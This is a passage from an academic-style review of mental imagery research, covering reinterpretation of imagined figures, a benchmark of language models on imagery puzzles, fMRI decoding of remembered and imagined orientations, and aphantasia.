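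They also make the new prediction that a larger image should take longer to rotate, and that the difference should grow with the angle, because their program rotates an image by sweeping through a region of cells and moving the points in it. They write that their data suggested this was right. In a commentary on their paper, Frederick Hayes-Roth of the Rand Corporation notes that they expect large images to be faster to examine but slower to rotate, and doubts that a single model yields both predictions. The model can yield both, because examining and rotating are different processes, but this supports Anderson's claim that size in an array has no fixed effect on time until the theorist specifies the process.

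### Imagery without arrays

Hinton's commentary, *Imagery without arrays*, proposes a code that uses "structural descriptions" rather than an array or a set of sentences. In these descriptions, nodes stand for objects and their parts, and labelled links give the spatial relations between them in three dimensions. Each object has its own frame of reference, which determines, for example, which way is up. A square tilted 45 degrees and an upright diamond have the same outline but look like different shapes because people assign them different frames.

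Such a description does not depend on the viewpoint. This is useful for recognising things but seems to make it unsuitable for mental images, since people imagine things from a particular viewpoint. Hinton therefore adds information about how each object's frame lies relative to the viewer. To work out a relation that is not in memory, the system chooses a viewpoint for one object, uses the stored relations to place the others, and gets the answer from their positions. Suppose somebody remembers that a lamp is two feet to the right of a book and a cup is three feet to the left of the lamp. If the book is straight ahead at 0, the lamp is at 2 and the cup is at −1, so the cup is one foot to the left of the book. A program could use these numbers to draw an array, but it would not need the drawing to find the answer.

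On this theory, rotating an image means gradually changing the numbers that give an object's orientation. Because the relations are three-dimensional, the theory covers rotation in depth, which people find as easy as rotation in the picture plane. Hinton doubts that a program could rotate objects in depth by shifting points in a flat array. He admits that he cannot say why people find continuous changes easier than jumps, but suggests that the answer may lie in how the brain handles continuous quantities.

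He also explains why people enlarge an image to examine it. Suppose two parts of a large image are at positions 10 and 12, and each stored number can be wrong by up to 0.1. The difference between them is 2, with an error of at most 0.2, or 10 per cent. If the image is ten times smaller, the parts are at 1 and 1.2, and an error of 0.2 is as large as the difference. Enlarging the image helps because the system recalculates the positions from the relations in memory, which have not shrunk. Kosslyn and Shwartz's 1977 program made details vanish and return by using two arrays, one a blurred copy of the other. Hinton asks why whatever inspects the blurred copy does not look at the clear one.

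His evidence against arrays comes from imagining a figure made of two equilateral triangles of the same size. One is upright, and the other is upside down with its tip on the middle of the first one's base. People can fairly easily imagine the triangles moving apart vertically. The same lines also form two overlapping parallelograms that slant in opposite directions, but people who have imagined triangles find it hard to discover the parallelograms and very hard to imagine them sliding apart sideways. An array would contain the same points in either case. In a structural description, triangles and parallelograms are different parts, and moving a part that the description does not contain would mean changing many relations at once.

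## Finding a second figure in a mental image

A person can look at a picture again and see something new in it. A drawing she took for a duck may turn out to show a rabbit as well, because the lines on the paper stay the same however she interprets them. If a mental image is a picture that still needs interpreting, people should be able to make such discoveries with their eyes closed. Slezak (1992), in *When Can Visual Images Be Re-Interpreted?*, presents this as a better test than response times, for which the picture theory and its rival predict the same results. He argues that discoveries should be easy if the picture theory is right but hard if Pylyshyn is right, because an image would then be a product of thought and have its meaning from the start.

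### The duck and the rabbit

The psychologists Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg published a test of this prediction in 1985. They had to exclude a shortcut. A person who knows that a figure can be a duck or a rabbit can imagine the duck, drop it and imagine the rabbit. She will seem to have reinterpreted one image when she has really replaced it with another. The participants therefore had to be people who did not know the figure. Reisberg and Chambers, in *Neither Pictures nor Propositions*, describe the procedure:

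1. Participants looked at several other ambiguous drawings, to make sure that they understood how such figures switch.
2. They saw the duck-rabbit for five seconds and formed a "mental picture" of it that they could draw later. Pilot tests had shown that five seconds is enough to memorise the figure but too short to find both animals.
3. They saw a drawing that can be either a chef or a dog, and the experimenters told them that shifting their gaze from one lower corner to the other might help them find the alternative.
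4. They recalled their image of the duck-rabbit and searched it for an alternative, with hints such as looking at the "east corner".
5. They drew the image on paper and searched the drawing, with the same hints if necessary.

None of the 15 participants found the other animal in their mental image, but all 15 found it in their own drawing a moment later. Chambers and Reisberg repeated the test with different instructions and with two more figures, a wire-frame cube that can seem to face either of two ways and a staircase that can seem to hang upside down. Counting each person's attempt at each figure separately, people found the other interpretation in none of 55 images but in 51 of 55 drawings. New participants who had never seen the original duck-rabbit could find both animals in the drawings of it, so the first group had remembered the figure well enough to draw it with both animals recognizable.

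The same thing happens with sounds. If someone keeps repeating "stress", a listener may start to hear "dress" or "rest". People who only imagined the repetitions reliably failed to hear another word, once the experimenters had ruled out guessing and quiet muttering.

### Umbrellas and musical notes

Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989), in *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*, set out to show that people can reinterpret images under better conditions. They read instructions to their participants instead of showing them test drawings. For example, they told participants to imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees to the left and place a capital J at the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella.

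In one experiment, 12 students mentally superimposed pairs of patterns, such as H and X, and named anything else they could see. They reported 120 geometric forms and 39 letters, numbers and familiar objects, including a tilted hourglass in the H and X. To test whether students could have guessed from the starting patterns, Finke and colleagues ran another experiment in which 12 new students tried to guess the final object after every step. Nobody guessed correctly after the first step, and only three of 72 attempts were correct after the second.

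Judging by their drawings, the students followed the instructions correctly in 48 of the 72 trials, and they identified the object in 23 of those. In those 48 trials, they recognised the umbrella in 10 of 11 and a musical note in 8 of 9, but the other four objects (a yield sign, a clock face, an hourglass and a pine tree) in only 5 of 28. So people can discover what an assembled image looks like, but they often fail to, even when the figure is simple and they have arranged it correctly.

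### Tasks that look alike and come out differently

Slezak went back to using drawings. He chose figures that people can easily see in a second way on paper, and explained the imagery task only after participants had memorised the figures.

| What people memorised | What they had to find in the image | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| A figure such as a duckling | Another figure, such as a rabbit, after a turn of 90 degrees | 8 of 100 trials |
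| One such figure, studied for three minutes | The same | 2 of 23 trials |
| A group of black shapes | Letters in the white space between them | 0 of 20 trials |
| Black shapes, seen one at a time | A white figure that seems to cover parts of them when they appear together | 1 of 30 trials |
| A heart, a pot or an M | A numeral, after removing the left half | 65 per cent of 54 trials |

People who had studied a figure for three minutes drew it accurately, so poor memory does not explain the failures. Practice in rotating other shapes did not help either. In an earlier version of the rotation task, people succeeded with 35 per cent of the figures, but nobody succeeded with the first figure, when they did not yet know there was something to look for. When Slezak pressed people to say what their rotated duckling looked like, many said it was a duckling on its back.

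Peterson, Kihlstrom and colleagues (1992), in *Mental images can be ambiguous*, returned to the duck-rabbit and similar figures and found conditions in which people can reverse their mental images of them. They distinguish reversals that only give the parts of an image a new meaning from reversals that also give the whole figure a new frame of reference, such as a different top or front. People often gave parts a new meaning in all conditions. They could also change the frame, particularly after an explicit or implicit suggestion. People reversed images made of "good" parts more often than images made of poor ones.

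These results refute the claim that nobody can reverse a duck-rabbit in imagination. Slezak doubts that they support the picture theory, because people who need special conditions to reverse an image may be solving a problem rather than seeing anything. His doubt is reasonable, but the contrast with perception is less sharp than he suggests. Chambers and Reisberg also gave hints to people who needed them when searching their own drawings, although hints that were enough to reverse a drawing did not help people reverse the image.

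### Which side is the top

Another pair of experiments by Reisberg and Chambers helps to explain the pattern. They told participants that the study was about memory for abstract shapes. Participants saw each shape for five seconds, imagined it, rotated the image and drew the result. The tenth shape was an outline of Texas lying on its side, with its eastern edge at the top. After participants had mentally rotated it upright, the experimenters told them that it resembled a familiar geographic form and asked which one. None of the 15 participants recognised Texas in the image, but eight did once they had drawn it.

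A different group of 15 went through the same series, but the experimenters asked them to think of one side of each shape as its top rather than rotate it. Seven recognised Texas in the image. Both groups had the same outline and ended with Texas the right way up. Reisberg and Chambers, like Hinton, appeal to the frame of reference that distinguishes a tilted square from a diamond. They add that when a shape turns in front of a viewer, the viewer usually keeps treating its old top as the top. People who rotated Texas presumably did the same and were left with an abstract shape on its side.

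This explanation covers most of the other results. The switch from duck to rabbit changes which way the animal faces, since the duck's bill, at the front, becomes the rabbit's ears, at the top. Slezak's duckling needs a new top, and his black shapes have to become background. But the instructions for the umbrella already put the curved part of the D above the J, where an umbrella's canopy belongs, and half a heart can become a 2 without changing its top or front. People seem to find a new figure fairly easily when it keeps the layout they have already assigned, but they rarely find one that needs a different layout unless someone suggests that layout.

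The explanation is incomplete. To see the hourglass, students had to turn a finished figure on its end, as with Texas, and they identified it in four of ten correct trials. In two of those four, they guessed it a step early by deciding to try a rotation.

Finke and colleagues suggest two mechanisms that could make changes of layout difficult, though both need more research. The parts of an image fade and have to be renewed one by one, so they may never all be present at once, and they can only switch together if they are. Or the switch may happen at an early stage of vision that works automatically on input from the eyes and that imagination cannot reach.

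### An image that comes with its meaning

Reisberg and Chambers conclude from the duck-rabbit and Texas results that mental images are neither pictures nor propositions. A picture is a physical thing that exists apart from its viewer, who has to work out what it shows and can get it wrong. An image, they argue, is a thought in a particular form. A thought is about whatever the thinker understands it to be about, so it would be absurd for someone to say that she believes she is thinking about tigers but might be mistaken. Likewise, an image of a duck has no separate drawing underneath that could also be a rabbit.

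Reisberg and Chambers nevertheless hold that images differ from other thoughts. Someone who merely thinks about a tiger can leave open whether it is standing or sitting and which way it faces. Someone who imagines a tiger has to decide these things, though not whether the tiger is hungry. They therefore agree with Pylyshyn that knowledge thoroughly shapes images, and with Kosslyn that imagery has special properties and shares a medium with perception. They add that what people see is also unambiguous. A viewer sees either a duck or a rabbit at any one moment, and only the drawing is ambiguous. She can go back to the drawing and interpret it afresh, which an imaginer can't do because she has no drawing.

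Finke and colleagues deny that having an interpretation by itself prevents an image from getting a new one. An image could consist of a picture with a caption, and the person imagining it could replace the caption. If it consisted only of a sentence, the person might lack the information for a new interpretation. The image would be interpreted in either case, so only experiments can show which account is closer to the truth. Reisberg and Chambers can reply that a new interpretation creates a new image, which replaces the old one. Finke and colleagues call this a decision about how to use the word "image". The disagreement shrinks if we distinguish an image's content from its vehicle, the internal state that carries the content. A new interpretation is a new content by definition, but the state that carried the old one may have survived with little change, and none of these experiments tracks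 that state.

Most of the experiments' findings are about content. People represent a shape as having a particular top, front, figure and background, just as a person can think of Venus as the evening star. The two Texas groups had seen the same outline but gave different answers because they took different parts of it to be the top. The successful drawings also show that people who couldn't find the second figure in their image still had detailed information about the shape.

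The evidence about code is weaker. Finke and colleagues describe two machines that photograph a draughtboard, store the pattern as a bitmap and record whether it contains an X. One machine then erases the bitmap and the other keeps it, so only the second can check later for a tilted plus sign. But they point out that a machine that kept the bitmap would also fail if it could not feed it back into its recognition program. So a person who fails to find the rabbit may still have a picture-like code that she cannot fully use.

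Finding a second figure does not require a picture-like code either. In the nine-bit code for squares, 010011001 stands for a square two cells wide in column 2 and row 3, and 100011001 stands for a square of the same size in column 4 and row 3. A program can work out from these numbers that the squares touch and form an oblong four cells wide and two high, although neither record describes an oblong and the program never fills in a grid. In the same way, a program could find an umbrella in a D and a J if it had a description of the position and angle of every stroke. This illustrates Anderson's point that a change of process can make up for a change of code.

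The experiments exclude two extreme views. A mental image of the figure must contain more than the label "duck", since nobody could draw the figure from the label alone. The image also cannot be a picture that the mind inspects exactly as it inspects a drawing, since people would then find the rabbit about as often in both.

### Language models and the umbrella

In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave large language models tasks like the umbrella one. The instructions and answers were both text, so McCarty and Morales hoped to learn whether language could be enough for a task that many psychologists thought required mental pictures.

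McCarty and Morales used 60 sets of instructions. Twelve came from Finke and colleagues, with clearer wording, and the other 48 were new, so they could not have been in the models' training data. In one new set, two small letters "o" are side by side and touching, with a third on top and a "v" underneath, which could be balloons, a bouquet or an ice cream. A hundred adults each listened to recordings of 15 sets and answered without drawing anything. Another 376 people rated, from 1 to 5, how well each answer described a picture of the intended result. McCarty and Morales rated the answers too and averaged the two ratings, so half of every score depends on judges who knew the intended answer.

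| Who answered | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro (OpenAI) | 3.31 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 2.65 |
| Qwen 3 VL (open model trained on text and images) | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 (open model trained on text) | 1.58 |

McCarty and Morales count o3 among the models that beat people, but its result (p = .0067) misses the stricter threshold of .0028 that they set because they made many comparisons. The advantage of the top three models is secure. GPT-5's score rose from 2.04 at the lowest reasoning setting to 3.35 at the highest, where it could produce more reasoning text before it answered. When o3 had to generate a picture at each step, its score fell to 2.77. This is poor evidence against a pictorial code because image generators often make mistakes when they combine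 parts, and a wrong picture can mislead the model.

McCarty and Morales infer that the best models probably solved the task by manipulating language, and that this seriously challenges the view that the task requires a pictorial format. Their logic is sound, because a task cannot require a picture-like code if a system without one can do it. It is less certain that these models have no such code, because the models that beat people can also take images as input, and their makers disclose little about how they work. Qwen 3 is a clearer example of a system trained on text, and it had the lowest score in the table. McCarty and Morales also consider the possibility that the best models gained visual knowledge from training on images and then use it in a language-like form.

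A system trained only on text need not use a code made of sentences between its input and output. Kosslyn's simulation used an array, though it ran on an ordinary computer. A language model might keep track of positions on something like a grid, or write coordinates in its reasoning text. McCarty and Morales mention evidence that text-only models can learn spatial concepts, and suggest that the best models may extract the spatial relations between the letters without forming a picture. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it measured only the models' answers, not their internal states.

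The result has limited bearing on the original dispute. Finke and colleagues concluded that mental images contain enough information about a shape's geometry for people to recognise it as something new. A language model's success with a description is consistent with this, since a description can also contain geometric information. It contradicts only the stronger claim that the task requires a picture.

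It also leaves open which code people use, because people and models could reach the same answer in different ways. The human scores are more direct evidence. Participants who rated their own imagery as more vivid did no better at the task, and the one person who reported no imagery had the fifth-highest score of the hundred. This suggests that the task is a poor measure of vivid imagery. It does not show that the participants used descriptions, since people may use the same code even if their images seem more vivid to some than to others.

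## Remembered and imagined patterns in the visual cortex

Anderson said that a grid of brain activity matching the picture of an object would be strong evidence for a picture-like code, though he doubted that anyone would find such a grid. The obvious place to look is early visual cortex, a region at the back of the brain that receives signals from the eyes before most of the cortex does. In each of its areas (V1, V2, V3 and so on), cells that respond to neighbouring points on the retina lie near one another, so the tissue forms a rough map of the retina. When somebody looks at a bright line, activity rises along a corresponding path in the map.

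The map gives much more space to the centre of view than to the edges, and each half of the brain covers the opposite half of the scene. A tilted line through the centre of view therefore produces two strips of activity, one in each hemisphere.

### The argument from layout

Kosslyn's 1979 model drew images in an array of cells. In a later version of his theory, which Pylyshyn describes, a "mind's eye" examines a mental image in a "visual buffer". Kosslyn identified this buffer with areas of early visual cortex because these areas preserve the layout of the retina and become active in some imagery tasks when people have nothing to look at. If the activity takes the shape of the imagined object on the surface of the cortex, the parts of the image lie in real space in the brain, as the picture theory says. In 1999, a group led by Kosslyn used magnetic stimulation, which disturbs activity in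 brain tissue, to add evidence that early visual cortex contributes to imagery.

Pylyshyn had argued that a spatial theory of images explains something only if it is literally about the brain, so this was the right kind of evidence. But he denies that it supports the picture theory. Imagining and seeing may share some mechanisms, but he finds no good evidence that either uses an inner display. A spatial layout in brain tissue does not show that the brain uses it as a display, where another process uses the position of activity to locate the parts of an object. Cells with related functions may lie close together simply because this keeps the connections between them short. An engineer could arrange a computer's memory cells in eight rows of eight to match a chessboard, but a chess program that fetches each cell by its number would play the same moves if the cells were scattered.

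Some of the behavioural results also fit poorly with a display on this surface. The map is flat, but the time people take to scan an imagined scene depends on distance in depth as well. If the outline of the duck-rabbit were on the cortex, people should find the rabbit more easily than they do, unless the processes that recognise objects cannot use the outline.

Pylyshyn distrusts experience as evidence even about ordinary vision. People take in very little at a glance, although they feel that they see a detailed panorama, and they often miss large differences between two alternating pictures.

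### Decoding a remembered tilt

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow nerve activity, in thousands of small blocks of brain called voxels. To look for more specific evidence than whether an area is active, researchers can fit a decoder to these measurements. A decoder is a procedure for recovering what a person is seeing, remembering or imagining.

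In *Decoding reveals the contents of visual working memory in early visual areas*, Harrison and Tong (2009) used a decoder to study working memory, which keeps information available for a few seconds. Six participants saw two gratings (patches of parallel stripes) with different tilts, one after the other. A cue then indicated which one to remember for the next 11 seconds. Every trial included both gratings, so the stimuli alone could not identify which one a participant was remembering.

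The decoder identified the remembered grating from activity in areas V1 to V4 with a mean accuracy of over 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It worked even for participants whose overall activity had returned to its resting level, so the information was in the pattern across voxels rather than the total amount of activity. The patterns resembled those that gratings evoke when people see them while attending to something else.

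These results supported the sensory recruitment hypothesis that the brain remembers a visual feature with the same machinery it uses to see it. However, the decoder only had to choose between two tilts, which requires just one bit of information. A label such as "leaning left" could provide that bit without any record of the stripes, so the results do not show that the brain keeps a faint copy of the grating.

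### From gratings and dots to a line

Kwak and Curtis (2022), *Unveiling the abstract format of mnemonic representations*, tested whether the remembered pattern is a copy by using two stimuli that share almost nothing except an angle. Eleven participants, including the two authors, saw either a drifting grating or a cloud of 900 moving dots. They remembered the grating's tilt or the dots' direction for 12 seconds, then turned a dial until a test stimulus matched their memory, earning more points for smaller errors. The test stimulus was of the same kind as the original, because a plain line might have encouraged participants to remember both the tilt and the direction as lines.

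The gratings were tilted about 15, 75 or 135 degrees clockwise from vertical. The dots moved in either direction along the same three axes, and the analysis treated opposite directions as the same angle. A decoder therefore had three options, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

During the delay, decoders trained on remembered gratings could identify the direction of remembered dots in several brain areas, and decoders trained on dots could identify the tilt of gratings. Decoding from one kind of stimulus to the other failed while people were looking at the stimuli, so the shared pattern appeared only in memory and did not come from a visual feature common to both. Eye movements are an unlikely explanation, since nearly 96 per cent of gaze measurements during the delay were within two degrees of the centre, and where people looked did not depend on the angle they were remembering.

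Kwak and Curtis then asked what the shared pattern looks like on the map of the retina. In a separate session, they had measured each voxel's receptive field, the part of the visual field that affects its activity. They could therefore take the responses during the delay and draw each one at the place in the visual field that its voxel covers. Duan and Curtis (2024), in *Visual working memories are abstractions of percepts*, later used the same method, and their formula for the height of the drawing at a point (*x*, *y*) is

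*S*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *β* · e^(−*d*² / 2*σ*²)

The sum runs over all the voxels in an area, where *β* is the strength of a voxel's response, *d* is the distance from the point to the centre of its receptive field, and *σ* is the width of the field. Each voxel adds a blurred spot to the drawing, and a stronger response makes the spot brighter. For example, a voxel with a response of 2 and a field 2 degrees wide adds 2 at the centre of the field, about 1.2 at a point 2 degrees away, and about 0.3 at a point 4 degrees away.

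In many visual areas, the spots formed a stripe through the centre of view at the remembered angle, for both gratings and dots. After participants had seen moving dots, the stripe was brighter at the end the dots had moved towards.

Kwak and Curtis used a computer model of V1 to check what the stripe resembles. The model's simulated responses to a picture of a single line formed a stripe much like the one they had found, while its responses to the gratings from the experiment formed a stripe at right angles to it. The remembered pattern therefore looked more like the response to seeing a line than the response to seeing the original grating.

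The stripe appears in drawings that researchers make from their knowledge of the receptive fields, while the activity itself is in separate places in the two hemispheres. The drawings also average the responses from many trials, so they could show a complete line even if only part of it was active on any one trial, as long as the active part changed between trials.

### Is the line the content or the code?

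People saw a grating or a cloud of dots, but the pattern is a single line through the centre of the screen, so it is not a copy of what they saw. It preserves the remembered angle but apparently not the stripes or the individual dots. An angle to the nearest degree, out of 180, can be stored in eight bits, while the positions of 900 dots in a single frame would take thousands.

Kwak and Curtis describe the line as a new "format", but their results fit two accounts. In one, the content is an angle of 15 degrees, and the brain stores it in a code that happens to form a line on the map. In the other, the brain uses the same code as in vision, but the content has changed from a grating to a line. The model of V1 supports the second account, because it produced the observed pattern from just an ordinary picture of a line. Kwak and Curtis themselves suggest that people may keep an imagined line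 in memory.

The second account gives the picture theory some support. If people imagine a line and its parts activate the corresponding parts of the map, the pattern depicts a line in Kosslyn's sense. But participants may have attended to the places where a line at the right angle would meet the edge of the stimulus, without imagining anything. Pylyshyn gave a similar explanation of the experiment in which people imagined a letter F on a visible grid. Attention can raise activity in the matching parts of the map without eye movements, so the gaze measurements do not rule out attention as the explanation.

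The task may also have encouraged people to use a line, since they had to report only an angle. Kwak and Curtis point out that people often recode what they remember to suit a task, for instance by remembering written words by their sound. They expect a simple location not to be recoded, because it is already as simple as its coordinates. The line may therefore be one of many forms that visual memory can take.

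Behavioural experiments also suggest that people do not simply keep a copy of moving dots. In *Turning Symbolic*, people remembered the direction in which a cloud of dots moved, then judged whether a second cloud moved clockwise or anticlockwise of it. Their judgments did not depend on whether the two clouds had the same contrast polarity (dots lighter or darker than the background) or appeared in the same place, but abstract pictures shown during the delay interfered with their judgments. *Turning Symbolic* speculates that people may use a learned association between directions and the hours on a clock face. Either an image of the clock hand, which is a line, or a verbal label such as "two o'clock" would help with the task.

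### Ruling out effects of the edges

The model's right-angled stripe points to a problem with experiments that use gratings. V1's response to a grating depends on both the grating's tilt and the position of its edges. The edges can create a broad pattern across the map, called an aperture bias, from which a decoder can recover the tilt even if it detects no signal from cells that respond to tilt itself.

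Duan and Curtis used this bias in an experiment with 16 participants, again including the authors. They cut gratings into rings around the centre or wedges that pointed towards it. The stripes had the same tilt in both versions, but the rings produced an aperture bias along the stripes, and the wedges produced one at right angles to them. If memory keeps a copy of the visual response, the copy should preserve this difference.

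In one task, people remembered a grating's tilt for 12 seconds. In the other, they saw the same grating twice and judged which version had the higher contrast, so they had no reason to remember its tilt. The results for V1 to V3 were as follows.

| Decoder trained on | Decoder tested on | Could it identify the tilt? |
|---|---|---|
| Viewed gratings of one kind | Viewed gratings of the other kind | No |
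| Remembered gratings of one kind | Remembered gratings of the other kind | Yes |
| Viewed gratings with rings | Remembered gratings of either kind | Yes |
| Viewed gratings with wedges | Remembered gratings of either kind | No |

The drawings matched the decoders' results. When people viewed gratings with wedges, V1 and V2 showed a line at right angles to the stripes. When people remembered the same gratings, the line followed the stripes. This is strong evidence against the remembered pattern being a faint copy of the visual response, because the two pointed in different directions.

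The experiment may also explain why Harrison and Tong found that remembered and viewed gratings produced similar patterns. A decoder trained on viewed gratings can work on remembered ones if the aperture bias happens to lie along the stripes. Decoding from viewing to memory succeeds often enough that *A gradual transition toward categorical representations along the visual hierarchy* treats it as an established result. A decoder trained on one state can therefore work on another even when the patterns have different causes.

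Duan and Curtis conclude that the sensory recruitment hypothesis needs revision, because memory and perception do not use interchangeable patterns. However, people attended to tilt in the memory task and contrast in the viewing task, so some of the difference between the patterns could come from attention. A viewing task in which people judged the tilt would help to separate the effects of attention from those of memory.

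### Attempted imagery in people with aphantasia

Aphantasia is a lifelong or acquired condition in which people report that they cannot form mental images at will. Researchers usually identify it with questionnaires, a method that goes back to 1880, when Francis Galton asked people to picture their breakfast table and describe what they "saw". Phillips, in *Aphantasia reimagined*, discusses why people who say they have no mental images often do well at tasks that seem to need them. Galton knew of some who had become distinguished painters. Such people may describe ordinary imagery in unusual terms, misjudge their own experience, have unconscious imagery, or solve the tasks in some other way.

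Brain scans seemed to offer a way to choose between these explanations. In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people with and without aphantasia tried to imagine simple patterns while a scanner recorded activity in V1. In a news report, *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia*, Dolan (2025) writes that 14 people with aphantasia and 18 with typical imagery took part. Besides asking people about their imagery, Chang and colleagues used a test in which people imagine a pattern and then see a different pattern with each eye. Imagining a pattern usually makes people more likely to see it, but doing so had little or no effect in the aphantasia group.

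Chang and colleagues cued participants in the scanner to imagine a particular coloured, striped patch in a particular place. Participants then rated how vivid the image was on a scale from 1 to 4, and those with aphantasia gave average ratings of about 1. The researchers could nevertheless decode what participants were trying to imagine, and did so equally well for people with and without aphantasia.

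The groups differed in how the patterns related to those for seeing. In people with typical imagery, a decoder trained on imagined patches could identify seen ones, and a decoder trained on seen patches could identify imagined ones. Neither decoder worked in people with aphantasia. When they tried to imagine a patch on one side, the response was stronger in the hemisphere on that side, whereas seeing a patch on one side mainly activates the opposite hemisphere.

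UNSW Sydney's *Mind blindness decoded* (2025), a press release on the study, says that this part of the brain "processes picture-like visual information" and that "any images that are produced remain unconscious". This describes the decoded activity as a picture that the person cannot see. But if the activity were read as a picture on the map of the retina, the stronger response would put the patch on the wrong side. The paper claims more cautiously that V1 contains a representation related to imagery, in which sensory information is reduced or transformed.

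In *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) object even to the phrase "imageless imagery", arguing that the patterns should not count as unconscious imagery because they lack the similarity to perception that researchers usually find in mental imagery. The two sides can agree about the data and still disagree about what an image is. If an image is any state that carries the content of what somebody is trying to imagine, people with aphantasia have images, but if it must also use a code like that of vision, the failed transfer is evidence that they don't.

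That evidence has limits. Duan and Curtis's decoders also failed to transfer from viewed gratings with wedges to memory, although the remembered pattern looked like the response to a viewed line. People with aphantasia might likewise produce a pattern that resembles seeing something other than the patch they were told to imagine. Chang and colleagues also found that V1 responded less strongly when this group looked at the patches, which may have made a decoder trained on seen patches less reliable. Their sample was small, and they did not track eye movements in the scanner, so small movements could have affected the results.

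Dolan also reports stronger activity in regions associated with language and hearing when people with aphantasia tried to imagine the patches. This fits the idea that they think about the patches in words. But activity in a language area does not show that the code is verbal, any more than activity in V1 shows that it is pictorial.

Other experiments have given mixed results. In *Sensory representations in primary visual cortex are not sufficient for subjective imagery*, blindfolded participants heard evocative sounds. In people with aphantasia, a decoder could identify the sounds from V1 when they only listened, but not when they tried to imagine what they heard. Trying to form an image may have weakened the information in V1 or changed it in a way that the decoder missed. The result may also differ from Chang and colleagues' because imagining what a sound depicts is more complicated than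 imagining a striped patch.

The conference abstract *Aphantasia* (Hong and Yoon, 2026) reports on four people, three of them with aphantasia. Hong and Yoon could decode the tilt of gratings that participants saw, remembered or tried to imagine, and they conclude that people with aphantasia form "sensory-like" representations. But the abstract reports no decoder that worked across the three conditions, so decoding the tilt in each condition does not show that the conditions share a code. In the imagery condition, participants saw arrows at the required angles and then had to imagine a grating. A participant who only remembered the arrow could produce a decodable pattern without imagining a grating.

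### Remembering without vivid images

If people remember a grating by imagining it, the remembered pattern should be weaker in people with faint mental images. Weber, Christophel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Working memory signals in early visual cortex are present in weak and strong imagers*. They compared two groups of 20 people, one from the top quarter of scores on a questionnaire about the vividness of imagery and one from the bottom quarter. Scores range from 16 (no imagery) to 80 (extremely vivid imagery), and the groups averaged about 71 and 41.

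Participants saw two gratings and remembered the tilt of one of them over a 10-second delay. The gratings could have any of 40 tilts, so the decoder had to estimate an angle rather than choose between two options. It used activity in V1 to V3, and its accuracy reached 12 per cent above chance about 5 seconds into the delay and stayed there until the end. Information about the other grating soon disappeared.

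Weber and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how well they remembered the tilt or how well the decoder recovered it. The scan results were about five times more likely if the decoder works at least as well for weak imagers as for strong ones than if it works better for strong ones. The decoder also worked above chance for the five participants who scored below 32, the usual threshold for aphantasia. That is a small sample, but the comparison of the larger groups makes it unlikely that a vivid image carries the information in most people.

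Weber and colleagues say that they tested memory, not imagery. Strong imagers may well use images when they remember, while weak imagers may get the same result by other means. The weak imagers scored lower than the strong ones on questions about visual imagery but not on questions about spatial imagery. A person who cannot imagine coloured stripes may still be able to think of a direction in space, which would be enough for this task.

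Weber and colleagues cite patients who became blind after strokes in the visual cortex but still reported vivid images, and patients with damage to the temporal lobes who lost imagery but could see fairly normally. Other people have decodable patterns in the visual cortex without reporting images. Together, these findings make it hard to maintain that the experience of an image always comes from a picture in early visual cortex. They do not rule out a picture-like code elsewhere, or one in early visual cortex that some people use for some tasks.

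### Information that the brain may not use

Most of this research relies on decoding, and Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein argue that information researchers can decode need not be information that the brain uses. Researchers train a decoder by giving it measurements from many voxels along with the correct answers. Perhaps nothing in the brain combines those signals in the same way. The decoder could be like an onlooker who learns a tree's age by counting the rings in its stump, information that the tree itself did not use. The same problem arises when researchers turn decoded brain activity into pictures, with the added difficulty that the result can be mistaken for an image in the brain.

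If a decoder can identify the tilt a person is remembering from recorded brain activity, and researchers have ruled out eye movements and similar explanations, the activity contains information about that tilt. If the decoder also works on a new kind of stimulus, the activity for the two kinds has something in common that the decoder can use. To claim that the brain uses this activity to represent the tilt, researchers also need evidence that some other process depends on the activity.

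Weber and colleagues found that participants whose remembered tilts were easier to decode also remembered them more precisely (*r* = .73), and this held for both strong and weak imagers. This link with behaviour is a first step, but a correlation between people cannot rule out that those who pay more attention or stay more alert have both better memories and clearer brain signals.

Duan and Curtis cite stronger evidence from variation within the same person. Trial-to-trial variation in the decoded tilt predicts the size of a person's error and how uncertain the person is. When a distracting stimulus distorts the decoded memory, the direction of the distortion predicts the direction of the error. General alertness would not explain why the decoded memory and the person's answer shift the same way. They could still shift together if another area stored the memory and sent a copy of its signals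 to visual cortex. Duan and Curtis acknowledge that researchers dispute whether these signals in early visual cortex are needed for memory.

An intervention can test this more directly. If disrupting V1 makes imagery or memory worse, as the 1999 experiment suggested for imagery, this shows that the task depends on the tissue, but not that the brain uses its layout as a picture. A more specific test would change activity at one place in the map. Suppose somebody is remembering a line tilted 15 degrees clockwise, and researchers add activity just clockwise of its upper end. The person should report a larger tilt if the brain gets the angle from the positions of active cells, and the same tilt if the line on the map is only a by-product.

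## Cognitive maps in brains and language models

Early visual cortex is laid out as a rough map of the retina, so researchers can ask whether the brain uses that layout. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, has no comparable layout, yet many scientists describe it as a map. They took the word from psychologists who had studied only the behavior of rats in mazes.

### From rats in mazes to the hippocampus

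Edward Tolman made the term "cognitive map" famous in a 1948 paper on rats and people. Many psychologists at the time explained learning as links between stimuli and responses, like the connections in a telephone exchange. Tolman instead compared the brain to a map control room, which turns incoming information into a tentative map of routes and surroundings. He thought that some of these maps are narrow strips along a route, that others cover a wide area, and that either kind can be wrong.

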